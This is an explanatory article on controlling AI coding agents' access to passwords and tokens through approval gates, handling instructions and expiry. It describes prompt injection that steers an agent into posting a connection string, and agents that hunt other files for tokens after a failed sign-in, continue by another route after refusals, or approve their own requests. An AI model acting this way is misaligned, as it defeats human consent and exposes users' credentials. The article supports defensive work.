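# Layered controls on AI access to secrets: consent gates, handling instructions and expiry

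## How an AI agent comes to hold a secret, and the three controls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an online service. Many of those tools require signing in, so an agent that does much useful work will eventually need a secret: a password, an API key (a string with which one program identifies itself to another) or an access token. A secret gives access to whoever holds it. An ordinary program uses a password only as its programmer specified, but a language model reads and writes text, so a model that can read a password can also repeat it in places nobody planned for.

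Three controls limit the risk. A person approves each release of a secret, instructions or software keep the agent from repeating the value, and access ends after a set time. How well they work together depends on whether they fail separately or a single event can defeat several at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Judging this requires knowing where a secret goes after an agent asks for it.

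### The path of one password

A developer might ask a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands in a software project, to add a column to the table of users in a database. Programmers make such a change with a migration, a script that alters the database's structure. The script needs a connection string, a line of text with the server's address, a user name and the password. In *Agent Vault*, loonshoot uses a very similar situation to demonstrate a prototype that sits between coding agents and a password manager.

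In a tool call, as AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* describes it, the model only proposes an operation and its arguments, and ordinary application code runs the operations it accepts and returns the results. Each result is added to the context, which is all the text the model can read at a given moment: instructions, conversation, files and earlier tool results. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which bring information in, and execution tools, which change something outside. The migration uses a retrieval tool to fetch the connection string and an execution tool, a shell, to run the script.

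Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, which the AI application presents to the model. The current specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not prescribe how.

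A careful team stores the password in a password manager, but a plain file is common. When a developer launches an application such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, the application starts its local MCP servers and passes them their credentials from a configuration file. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a study by the identity company Okta, found that the default permissions on these files let every user of the machine read them. The MCP server can query the database without showing the model the password, but an agent with permission to read files could still open the configuration file.

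Agent Vault instead requires a person's approval. The agent calls a tool with the name of the secret and a reason for the request. The developer gets a link on her phone and taps "approve", and the tool returns the connection string as plain text, which puts the password in the agent's context.

The secret also goes to another company's computers, because the model behind a coding agent usually runs on its provider's servers and can read only what the application sends there. Anthropic's *Data usage*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, lists all user prompts and model outputs among the data sent over the network, encrypted in transit.

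Next the model has to use the password, which it can do only by writing it somewhere. It might put the connection string in front of the migration command, or save it in a settings file that the script reads. Any secret released as a plain value is therefore copied at least once. An echo is a further copy that the task did not need, such as one in a reply that quotes the command, an error message that includes the whole connection string, or generated code that contains the password.

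A log can form even if the model is discreet. Claude Code keeps a plaintext transcript of each session on the developer's machine, for 30 days by default. On its own servers Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard, and consumers' data for 30 days or, if they allow its use for improving models, for five years. Organisations on the enterprise plan can arrange for no retention at all, but Anthropic's *Zero data retention* makes exceptions: the company may hold a session for up to two years if it flags a policy violation, and some of its models require retention by default. These copies are not equally dangerous, since an encrypted disk in a data centre is a harder target than a readable file on a laptop. Still, one approved request has put the same password in several places, and the developer chose none of them. (Agent Vault's own audit log shows that a record need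 not be a copy. It holds the name of the secret, the reason and the decision, and leaves the value out.)

Copies matter because the database accepts the password from anyone. In *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a standard for access tokens on the web, Jones and Hardt (2012) define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. They advise against putting such a token in a web address because addresses very often end up in logs. Their sample token expires after 3,600 seconds. A database password also works for any holder, but it is usually a static secret, one that works until someone changes or revokes it.

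### Five stages from a release to a breach

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of exposure as a five-stage chain in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They work for Corvic AI, which has its own credential vault to promote, but the chain does not depend on that product.

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters the system in a user's message, a source file, a tool definition or an MCP configuration file. In the migration it enters as a tool result, a route that their list omits.
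2. Propagation: the context, the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
3. Trigger: an attacker's text, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: the secret authorises an action, and broad privileges make for a broad action. With the migration password, someone could read the users table or delete it.
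5. Persistence: a long-lived secret goes on working outside the agent, the session and the company's own systems.

The chain classifies threats but doesn't estimate how often any stage occurs, and the small experiments in the same paper test Corvic's vault, not the chain. The order is also looser than the numbering suggests, because a thief who copies a transcript from a laptop goes from propagation to execution without any trigger in the agent. The chain is useful because it shows where the sequence can be broken. Kenney and colleagues argue that if no reusable secret ever enters the context or the environment in which the agent's code runs, most of the places where copies form never receive one. Execution is still possible, because an agent that holds no secret can carry out a destructive operation for which it has authority.

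### Mistakes, injected text and thieves

The migration password can do harm in three ways, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

The agent may leak a secret by mistake. It writes the connection string into the migration script, the developer commits the script (records it in the project's version history) and the project goes up on GitHub, where anyone can read it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a security company's yearly count of leaked secrets, reports that 3.2 percent of the public commits that named Claude Code as co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, against 1.5 percent of all public commits. The difference is weaker evidence of careless agents than it looks, because from April those commits were about twice as long as the average, a person made the final decision on each of them, and the data do not separate secrets that the agent had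 fetched from secrets already in the project. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the report gives a rate of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits for August, the worst month, and a yearly average of 3.2 percent cannot be higher than that. By December the rate had dropped to 13 per 1,000, about the human level. Agents do leak secrets into code, but this evidence gives little support for the claim that by the end of 2025 they did so more often than people.

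Someone else may also steer the agent. Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Suppose that before writing the migration, the agent reads a help page that an attacker has edited to include a line telling it to post the project's connection string to a web address. That line arrives as text in the same context as the developer's request. Kim and colleagues call the attack indirect when the attacker plants the text in material that the agent will retrieve, and direct when the attacker controls part of the input. According to the same survey, attackers have already used prompt injection to get into private GitHub repositories. Training the agent to be careful with passwords would only partly help, because the agent isn't making a slip of its own and may carry out the attacker's request competently.

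Thieves can steal secrets without going through an agent. Malware called an infostealer searches a computer for the folders where programs keep credentials, and Winterford and colleagues point out that two common infostealers search the folders where Claude Desktop and the code editor VS Code keep their configuration files. Copies can also leak through backups and shared workstations. In an attack called Shai-Hulud 2, tampered software packages collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of the machines were automated build servers rather than workstations, and the malware did not reach the folders where agents keep their memory, so the count is weak evidence about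 agents' own copies. It does show that an agent's transcript would be one of many files on a machine that contain secrets.

The same report is the usual reference for the scale of the whole problem. GitGuardian detected 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. Of these, 24,008 unique secrets were in MCP configuration files, which hand credentials to agents' tools. Only 2,117 of them still worked when tested, and 14 percent of the working ones were connection strings for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, which are what the migration needs. Of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, 64 percent still gave access when the company retested them in January 2026.

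These figures come from a vendor, GitGuardian (2026), which uses the press release for the report to present its own platform for detecting and managing secrets. It therefore benefits from large numbers, and it uses its own detectors to determine what counts as a secret. For the kinds of secret that most often produce false alarms, it does count only those found to be valid when they first appeared, and it ran its improved filter over the data back to 2021 to make the years comparable. But most of the 28.6 million secrets have nothing to do with agents, and the total measures how many secrets are exposed in the environment where agents now work, not the damage that agents do.

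### What each control tries to reduce

The first control to act is the consent gate, which withholds a secret until a person approves its release. In Agent Vault, the person approves by tapping on their phone. The gate is meant to prevent wrongful release, for instance when the agent requests the production password but only needs the test database, or when injected text prompted the request. A standing approval, which also covers later requests ("don't ask again"), saves the person some taps but weakens the check. The gate cannot control what the agent does with a secret after receiving it, a limit loonshoot acknowledges in Agent Vault.

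The next control limits copying and takes two forms that are easily confused. A handling instruction is a written rule for what the model may do with a secret, for example never to repeat it in a reply or write it to a file. It works only if the model complies. A technical restriction is software that limits what can happen to the secret whatever the model does. It may strip passwords from logs, or add the password to a request only after the request has left the agent, so that the model never receives it. Both forms are meant to reduce the number of copies, and so the number of places where a thief might find the secret.

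Expiry acts last and also takes two forms, which are independent of each other. The approval window is the period in which the agent may fetch the secret again without a new approval. The credential lifetime is the period in which the service accepts the secret. In one of Agent Vault's sample configurations, the approval window lasts 15 minutes. After that, the agent has to ask again, but a connection string in yesterday's transcript still opens the database, because the database doesn't check the approval window. Only a short credential lifetime makes a stolen copy worthless.

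None of the three controls limits what the password permits while it is valid. If the password's account can delete the users table, so can an agent that fetched the password properly or a thief who stole it. The database's administrator sets the account's permissions, which Kenney and colleagues treat as a separate requirement that no way of storing or releasing the secret can replace.

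## Consent gates: what a person approves when releasing a secret

A consent gate withholds a secret until a person approves its release. It works only if the agent has no other way to get the secret, and the person deciding can see what the request contains and is free to refuse it.

Agents can break the first condition without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that failed to sign in partway through a task. It then searched configuration files and environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) for other tokens, without asking for permission. If one of those places contains a copy of the migration password, the agent may find it even after the developer refuses the request.

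A consent gate is easily confused with authentication, which establishes who someone is. A fingerprint reader authenticates the person at the keyboard, and a database authenticates whoever presents the right password. A consent gate needs authentication because otherwise anyone could give the approval, but a matching fingerprint doesn't show what its owner thinks she is approving.

A policy rule that allows or refuses requests is not a consent gate, because no person decides when a request arrives. For example, an "allow" rule might release the test password to every agent in the project, or a "never" rule might refuse them the production password. An "ask" rule does create a consent gate, because it passes the request to a person. A standing approval begins as consent and then works like an "allow" rule, since software applies the first answer to later requests that nobody has looked at.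 Claude Code's auto mode is not a consent gate either, because a second model, rather than a person, checks the agent's commands and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

### What an approval can cover

A developer who taps "approve" agrees to whatever the request describes. A full description has five parts, and each protects against a different mistake.

- The secret. If the request doesn't name one, a single approval may open the whole store, and an agent that needed the test password can read the production password too.
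- The requesting session. A developer with six agents running can't otherwise tell whether the request comes from the agent she gave the migration to or from one that should be correcting spelling.
- The command or destination. Without it she approves possession of the password but no particular use, and the same password can add a column, delete the table or go to a stranger's server.
- The stated reason. Without one she has nothing to compare with the task she set.
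- The duration. An approval with no end becomes a standing approval.

Software can check which secret a request names and which command will receive it, but the stated reason is only text that the agent wrote, and an injected instruction can include a convincing one. A session's name may be no more reliable. *svault-ai 1.0.0*, the documentation of a small secret store for agents, warns that callers supply their own names and that an agent could keep changing its name. The store therefore also caps how many times all callers combined can read one secret in a short period.

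An approval can also go out of date. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists the "rug pull", in which someone changes the tools or descriptions on a remote MCP server after a user has approved them. The user approved a tool by name, and the tool with that name now behaves differently.

Even an honest reader of the record may misjudge how far an approval extends. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted, the checking model let 17 percent through. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had recognized the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history.

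### Agent Vault's request flow

Agent Vault, the prototype from the migration example, handles a request in five steps.

1. The agent calls a tool that lists the names of the available secrets without their values.
2. It calls another tool with the name of one secret and a reason, for instance that it has to run migration 0042. This call does not return until the developer answers.
3. Agent Vault creates an approval page at a web address with a random 16-character identifier. A service called ngrok gives the page a public address, so that the developer can open it on her phone even if the agent runs on a remote machine with no screen.
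4. The link appears in her terminal or chat. The page displays the name of the secret, the reason and the time, with a button to approve and a button to deny. It never displays the value.
5. If she approves, Agent Vault fetches the value from the password manager and returns it to the agent as plain text. If she denies, the agent receives a denial message. The link then stops working.

The approval page shows the secret and the reason. In loonshoot's example, it has no field for the requesting session or for the command that will use the password, and the duration comes from a configuration file. An agent can request several secrets at once, which saves taps, but the developer then has to approve or deny the whole list.

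A more serious gap is that Agent Vault doesn't authenticate the person who approves. Anyone with the link can approve a request, and loonshoot acknowledges that an agent on the same machine can approve its own. The approval server runs on that machine too, so an agent with a shell may need to do little more than open the page. The log will then record an approval even though no person made the decision.

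The store documented in *svault-ai 1.0.0* has a stricter check. Once the store has sealed a secret, someone must re-enter the master credential to approve further access, even if the store is already unlocked. If a developer leaves her desk with the store open, the agent therefore can't treat that as approval. The documentation adds that none of this stops a hostile program running under the same user account.

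### Agent Secret and the exact command

Kovyrin (2026), in *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, starts from the opposite fault. The command-line tool for the password manager 1Password can require Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint check, before it releases anything. This authenticates the approver well and stops a background program from silently reading secrets. Kovyrin found the prompt informative enough when one command was running in one terminal, because the person who had just typed the command knew why the prompt had appeared.

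When many agents run in parallel, a developer who sees a fingerprint prompt may no longer know which agent caused it, which secrets it requested, why it needs them or what command will receive them. Approving the prompt also gave short-term access to whole vaults, so an agent could expose secrets unrelated to its task.

Kovyrin's answer is Agent Secret, a macOS program that sits between agents and 1Password. The agent asks Agent Secret to run one specific command with specific secrets, instead of asking for a password, and gives a reason. The prompt shows the command, the directory it will run in, the 1Password account and the exact references of the secrets. If the developer approves, the process that runs the command receives the values. For the migration, she would see the migration command and the project's directory. A request to send the password elsewhere would have to appear as a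 different command.

| Part of the approval | Agent Vault | Agent Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Name on the approval page | Exact references in the prompt |
| Requesting session | Absent | No name, but the directory is a clue |
| Command or destination | Absent; the agent receives the value | Exact command in the prompt; its process receives the value |
| Reason | The agent's own words | The agent's own words, or a line in the project's settings |
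| Duration | A setting in a configuration file | A setting in the project's profile, ten minutes in one example |

Kovyrin's team has used Agent Secret daily for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days. Kovyrin writes that a request was sometimes the first sign that an agent was about to do something nobody had intended. Kovyrin built the tool, and does not say how many requests the team refused or how many bad ones it missed.

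The exact command also doesn't show everything the person is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine although approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The migration command has the same weakness. An agent that can edit the migration script could add a line that prints the connection string, and the developer would see the same prompt as before.

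### How closely people look

A consent gate also depends on the attention of the person approving requests. Security researchers call it approval fatigue when requests pile up and people stop examining them.

Anthropic's first account of auto mode reported that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent. The rate alone proves little, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. This is more informative because it shows that they do refuse things, though a plan also gives them more to object to, including matters of taste. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, which avoids the prompts altogether.

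An experiment in the same article tested whether reviewers notice danger. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

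The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for part of the drop. The testers had no code or secrets of their own at stake, and the prompts concerned commands in general, not releases of secrets. Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default. Still, the testers caught so few of the dangerous commands (13.6 percent) that more careful reviewers could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

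People seem to take somewhat more care when approving access to secrets than when approving other actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 percent for access to the internet and connected tools.

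Neither careful code review nor knowledge of the risks was associated with closer review of approvals. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. It seems unlikely that knowing about incidents makes people careless, and a survey taken at one time can't establish that. These developers may watch the agent's output and rely on interrupting it, a possibility Wu and colleagues raise.

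For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. But 61.7 percent of survey respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and interviewees ruled out passwords and tokens in particular.

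Both surveys rely on self-reports, which probably make developers look more careful than they are. In both, secrets were among the things developers said they guarded most closely, which is encouraging for a consent gate that handles only secrets. Even so, about one in five developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often let an agent read secrets or sensitive files without looking closely.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files: 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm. After labelling 100 reports by hand, they had an agent label all of them and checked its work. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision, with a slight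 overlap between the two groups. One prompt, from the coding agent Codex, was a dense line of shell code, and the user chose not to be asked again about that kind of command.

Public reports record failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented harm. More of the reported failures involved a review that the user had switched off than a prompt the user couldn't understand, and better wording would not have helped people who saw no prompt.

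### Whether approval by habit is worth anything

One objection is that consent is meaningless if people approve by habit. A reviewer who approves every request filters out nothing, and the log then contains a decision that nobody really made. Anthropic's figure of 5 percent late in a session is close to that case.

People approve actions selectively when they understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent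 of the overreach. In this group, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 percent allowed the public post.

That is far better than 13.6 percent, and plain wording may be part of the reason. But the studies also differ in their participants and tasks, and people stay more alert when seven of eighteen requests are suspicious than when only one is in a long session. An association reported by Wu and colleagues also suggests that clear information may help. Developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, less often approved the reading of secrets without close review. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents preview the effects of an action, but they present the idea that this improves decisions as a hypothesis for others to test.

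Zhong and colleagues propose reducing the number of prompts and improving the ones that remain. They built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. Because the user can undo these changes, the agent doesn't have to ask about each one. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS has to stop that access before it happens. For example, a malicious component in a project might try to read the user's private login key when an agent builds the project. An ordinary prompt would show the user a harmless-looking build command, but YoloFS shows a request to read the key file, which the user can refuse. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed less interaction from users and matched the usual success rate of 99 percent. This is evidence that fewer interruptions needn't slow the work,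 but the test didn't measure whether people judge the remaining prompts better.

In Yan's experiment, filtering out harmless actions did not help participants block more of the overreaching ones. In one version, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, no better than those who saw all eighteen actions.

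In another version, participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Prompts dropped from 18 to about 11 on average, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who reviewed each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

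The result for private information is the most relevant to secrets. No task in the simulated day required private information, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants also often went against their stated preferences. In 56 cases, a participant was prompted about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

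The experiment lasted only about eleven minutes and put no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited extra participants for the group that wrote rules, though the main result held without them. Eighteen prompts are too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured after fifty, so fewer prompts may well help over a long working day. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that people will judge each prompt better simply because there are fewer of them.

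Another response is to require approval only for risky releases. Wu and colleagues recommend that low-risk actions proceed automatically, risky ones wait for approval, and some be prohibited. For Agent Vault, loonshoot similarly advises asking every time for production secrets and using approval windows for routine work. Anthropic argues that auto mode outperforms the average user, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

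Someone then has to decide which releases are risky, and past approvals are a poor guide. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Yan is more willing to use past approvals, but only to suggest a narrower rule that the user must confirm, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient. Secrets are simpler to judge because a team can know in advance what a password opens. It can require approval for the production database without studying anyone's habits.

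A person who approves requests out of habit is a weak defence against a bad request in a stream of good ones, but probably a better defence against one that arrives unexpectedly. A developer who has approved forty sensible requests from an agent will probably approve the forty-first, even if injected text produced it. She may well hesitate if a request for the production password arrives on her phone while she is at dinner and has no agent running. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6 percent said they check unexpected requests more carefully. A standing approval removes even that protection, because the developer never sees the request.

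### What remains after a perfect decision

Even if the developer reads and understands every request and never approves a wrong one, the agent may get around her refusals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues distinguish refusing one action, such as reading a password file, from ruling out any approach that needs the password. An agent that treats every refusal as covering only one action will look for another copy of the password.

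Her approvals settle even less, because the gate cannot control how the agent uses a secret after its release, and the agent may do more with its access than she intended. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had stayed within its permission, and a password that opens the whole database allows the same kind of overreach.

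In the migration, the developer was right to approve the connection string for adding one column. But if an hour later the agent opens the help page with the injected instruction, it already has the password, so no link appears on her phone.

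## Handling instructions: telling a model not to repeat a value

In the migration, once the developer has approved the release and the connection string is in the agent's context, often only a handling instruction discourages the agent from quoting it, and that works only if the model complies. loonshoot compares giving a value to an agent with typing it into a terminal, but unlike a terminal, an agent writes summaries, reports and commit messages that could include the value.

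### Where an instruction can stand

The instruction can reach the model in several ways, which differ in when the model reads it and how specific it can be.

- The system prompt is the standing text at the head of every conversation. Some coding agents, such as OpenCode, add a project's rules file to it, often named AGENTS.md. An instruction here applies from the start, but its author has to write it without knowing which secrets the agent will fetch.
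- The tool description comes from the developer of the MCP server. The model reads it before asking for a secret, so it can influence the request as well as the use, for example by recommending the test password.
- A skill file is a package of instructions for one kind of task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of agents that use such files, includes a sample with four rules for secrets. The agent may read them but must mask them in output, may write them only if the user confirms, may send them only in encrypted form to a known address, and may never log them.
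- The tool result carries the secret itself. Agent Vault could add a sentence about this password and this task, which would then arrive exactly when the agent needs it. The drawback is that injected instructions also arrive in tool results, and a model trained to distrust orders found there may disregard this one too.

An instruction may also disappear during compaction, the step in which many agents replace the full context of a long session with a summary. The worst summary would keep a password but drop the rule about it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules and found that, on average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Agents kept what they could read again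 from disk, so a rule in a project file should outlast one that came with a tool result.

A rule may also weaken simply because a conversation is long. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites research in which models followed prohibitions less as conversations grew, even without any summary. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models converse on behalf of users whose personal details they knew. The models leaked up to three times as much over six turns as over one. Even over six turns, the rates were low. Qwen3 4B disclosed about 4.7 percent of the details it should have withheld, and Llama 3.1 8B about 0.8 percent.

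### What a short instruction covers

For the migration, Agent Vault might return the connection string with this text:

> This connection string contains a password. Use it only to run migration 0042. Do not repeat it in a reply, write it to a file or send it to any other address. If a command prints it, do not quote the output.

That is about as much as most people would write. It covers some of the places where an echo can form and misses others.

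| Place | Does the example cover it? | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Yes | The agent quotes an error message without noticing the password inside it |
| Session log | No | The application saves the tool result, whatever the model writes next |
| Generated code | Yes, because code goes into a file | The agent concludes that the script can't run without the password |
| Command line | No, because running the migration is the permitted use | The shell keeps the command in its history |
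| Commit | Only for files the agent writes | The agent commits an older settings file that already contains the password |
| Memory | Probably, if the agent treats its notes as files | A summary of the session includes the password |

The session log is the largest gap. An instruction can prevent only the copies that the model itself writes, and it can't prevent those in the application's log or on the provider's servers. Software can enforce some of the same rules, for instance by removing the password from the log. Anything a command prints also returns to the context, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) lists this route among those that existing secret detectors don't cover.

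Adding rules to an instruction, the obvious repair, can cause new failures. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file for programming work. Two of the rules conflicted on the test tasks. The first required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and the second required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Three agents followed the second rule. Codex CLI followed the first, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. The tests were based on Dhuri's own reading of the conflict, so the drop doesn't mean that Codex had become a worse programmer. But a rule about secrets could cause similar trouble. An agent that takes "do not write it to a file" literally may refuse to create the settings file that the migration needs.

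An instruction such as "keep the password private" also combines three demands. The agent should refuse to state the value when asked, leave it out of text where nobody asked for it, and send it only to its intended recipient. Models are best at refusing. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues asked eight commercial models outright for a number the models had been told to protect, and all 160 requests failed. Determined attackers succeed more often, as the title of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) indicates. In the migration, though, nobody asks for the password, so the agent is more likely to copy it while doing something else or send it to the wrong place.

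### Copying a secret in passing

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* recounts a case from the security company NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, in a configuration file that also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. In a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it instead retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

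An instruction not to repeat secrets would not have prevented this exposure, because reading the file was enough to send its contents out. The exposure began with a written instruction that pointed the assistant to a file full of secrets when it needed only one. Moving the GitLab token to its own file would have helped more than any warning. The assistant could evidently recognise the mistake, but only after making it. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer says that agents don't retain rules between sessions and sometimes break the ones they have. A rules file deals with the first problem because the agent rereads it each session.

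NordLayer observed the case with its own monitoring product, AI Scout, and benefits from such stories. TechRadar names neither the assistant nor the customer and mentions no outside check. The case is an example of how careless exposure happens, but it can't show how common it is.

Dhuri found a similar slip by accident. A mistake in the test software had left four providers' API keys in every agent's environment, and in one run an agent listed its environment and printed all four. No agent used another provider's key. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 matches for API key patterns in posts and comments by 101 agents. A match may not be a working key, and the count doesn't show how many of those agents had been told to keep keys private.

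The best evidence that an instruction can prevent copying concerns generated code. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models the credentials for a set of service accounts and instructed them, in the project's rules file, not to write these into the source code. Each model worked through twelve programming tasks in random order. The researchers repeated the series ten times, with and without code comments containing arguments against the rule. The models rarely broke the rule, even late in the series.

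The instruction may be only part of the reason the agents kept passwords out of the code. In a reversed version, the rules file ordered the agents to put the passwords in the code for convenience, while comments warned of the security risk. GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 disobeyed the rules file more and more often as the tasks went on. Training has apparently given these models a habit of keeping passwords out of source code, which makes an instruction to do so easy to follow. The experiment had no condition without an instruction, which would have separated the effect of the instruction from that of the habit. It also checked only the code, so a model could have quoted a password in a reply without affecting the result.

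Not every protective rule is this robust. Another rule in the same study required agents to anonymise personal data, but Grok Code Fast 1 broke it when comments in the code contained arguments that the full data were more useful.

### Sending a secret to the wrong recipient

An agent has to send a password somewhere to use it. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents check where they are sending it. They invented 15 services, including banks, shops and health portals, and gave each agent made-up account details and tools for opening pages and submitting forms. Some of the sign-in pages were phishing pages, which are fakes that collect passwords. Each phishing case had a genuine counterpart, so an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything. The researchers counted leaks from a log of the submitted data and ignored what the agents said they had done.

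When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, the seven models leaked information in 19.9 percent (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7 percent (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) of the phishing cases. They failed to sign in for at most 13.7 percent of the genuine ones. Some phishing cases used a page at the correct address with an unencrypted connection, which an attacker could exploit only by intercepting the connection. Every model leaked in more than 80 percent of these cases. Without them, Sonnet 5's leak rate would drop to about 10 percent, while Llama's would stay near 76 percent.

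Ahmed and colleagues also varied the instructions. General advice to act safely and use good judgement did little. Sonnet 5 leaked less often, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama leaked somewhat more. Telling the agent to compare the page's domain with the official one worked much better, at least when the agent also received the official domain. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9 to 22.4 percent, and it completed more of the genuine sign-ins. Agents still leaked over unencrypted connections because they checked only the domain, as instructed.

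The strictest instruction was what Ahmed and colleagues call a vault policy. They tested it on agents that were sorting an inbox, with no request from the user to sign in anywhere. An agent could enter account details only on the service's official domain, matched exactly. If a message asked for something to be done to an account, the agent had to find its own way to that domain. Compared with no added instruction, the policy had these effects:

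| Model | Leak rate (percent) | Genuine tasks completed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 → 0.0 | 21.9 → 39.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8 → 15.6 | 63.5 → 47.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 43.8 → 12.5 | 12.5 → 59.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.7 → 6.2 | 68.8 → 12.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.4 → 21.9 | 69.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.1 → 46.9 | 68.8 → 43.8 |

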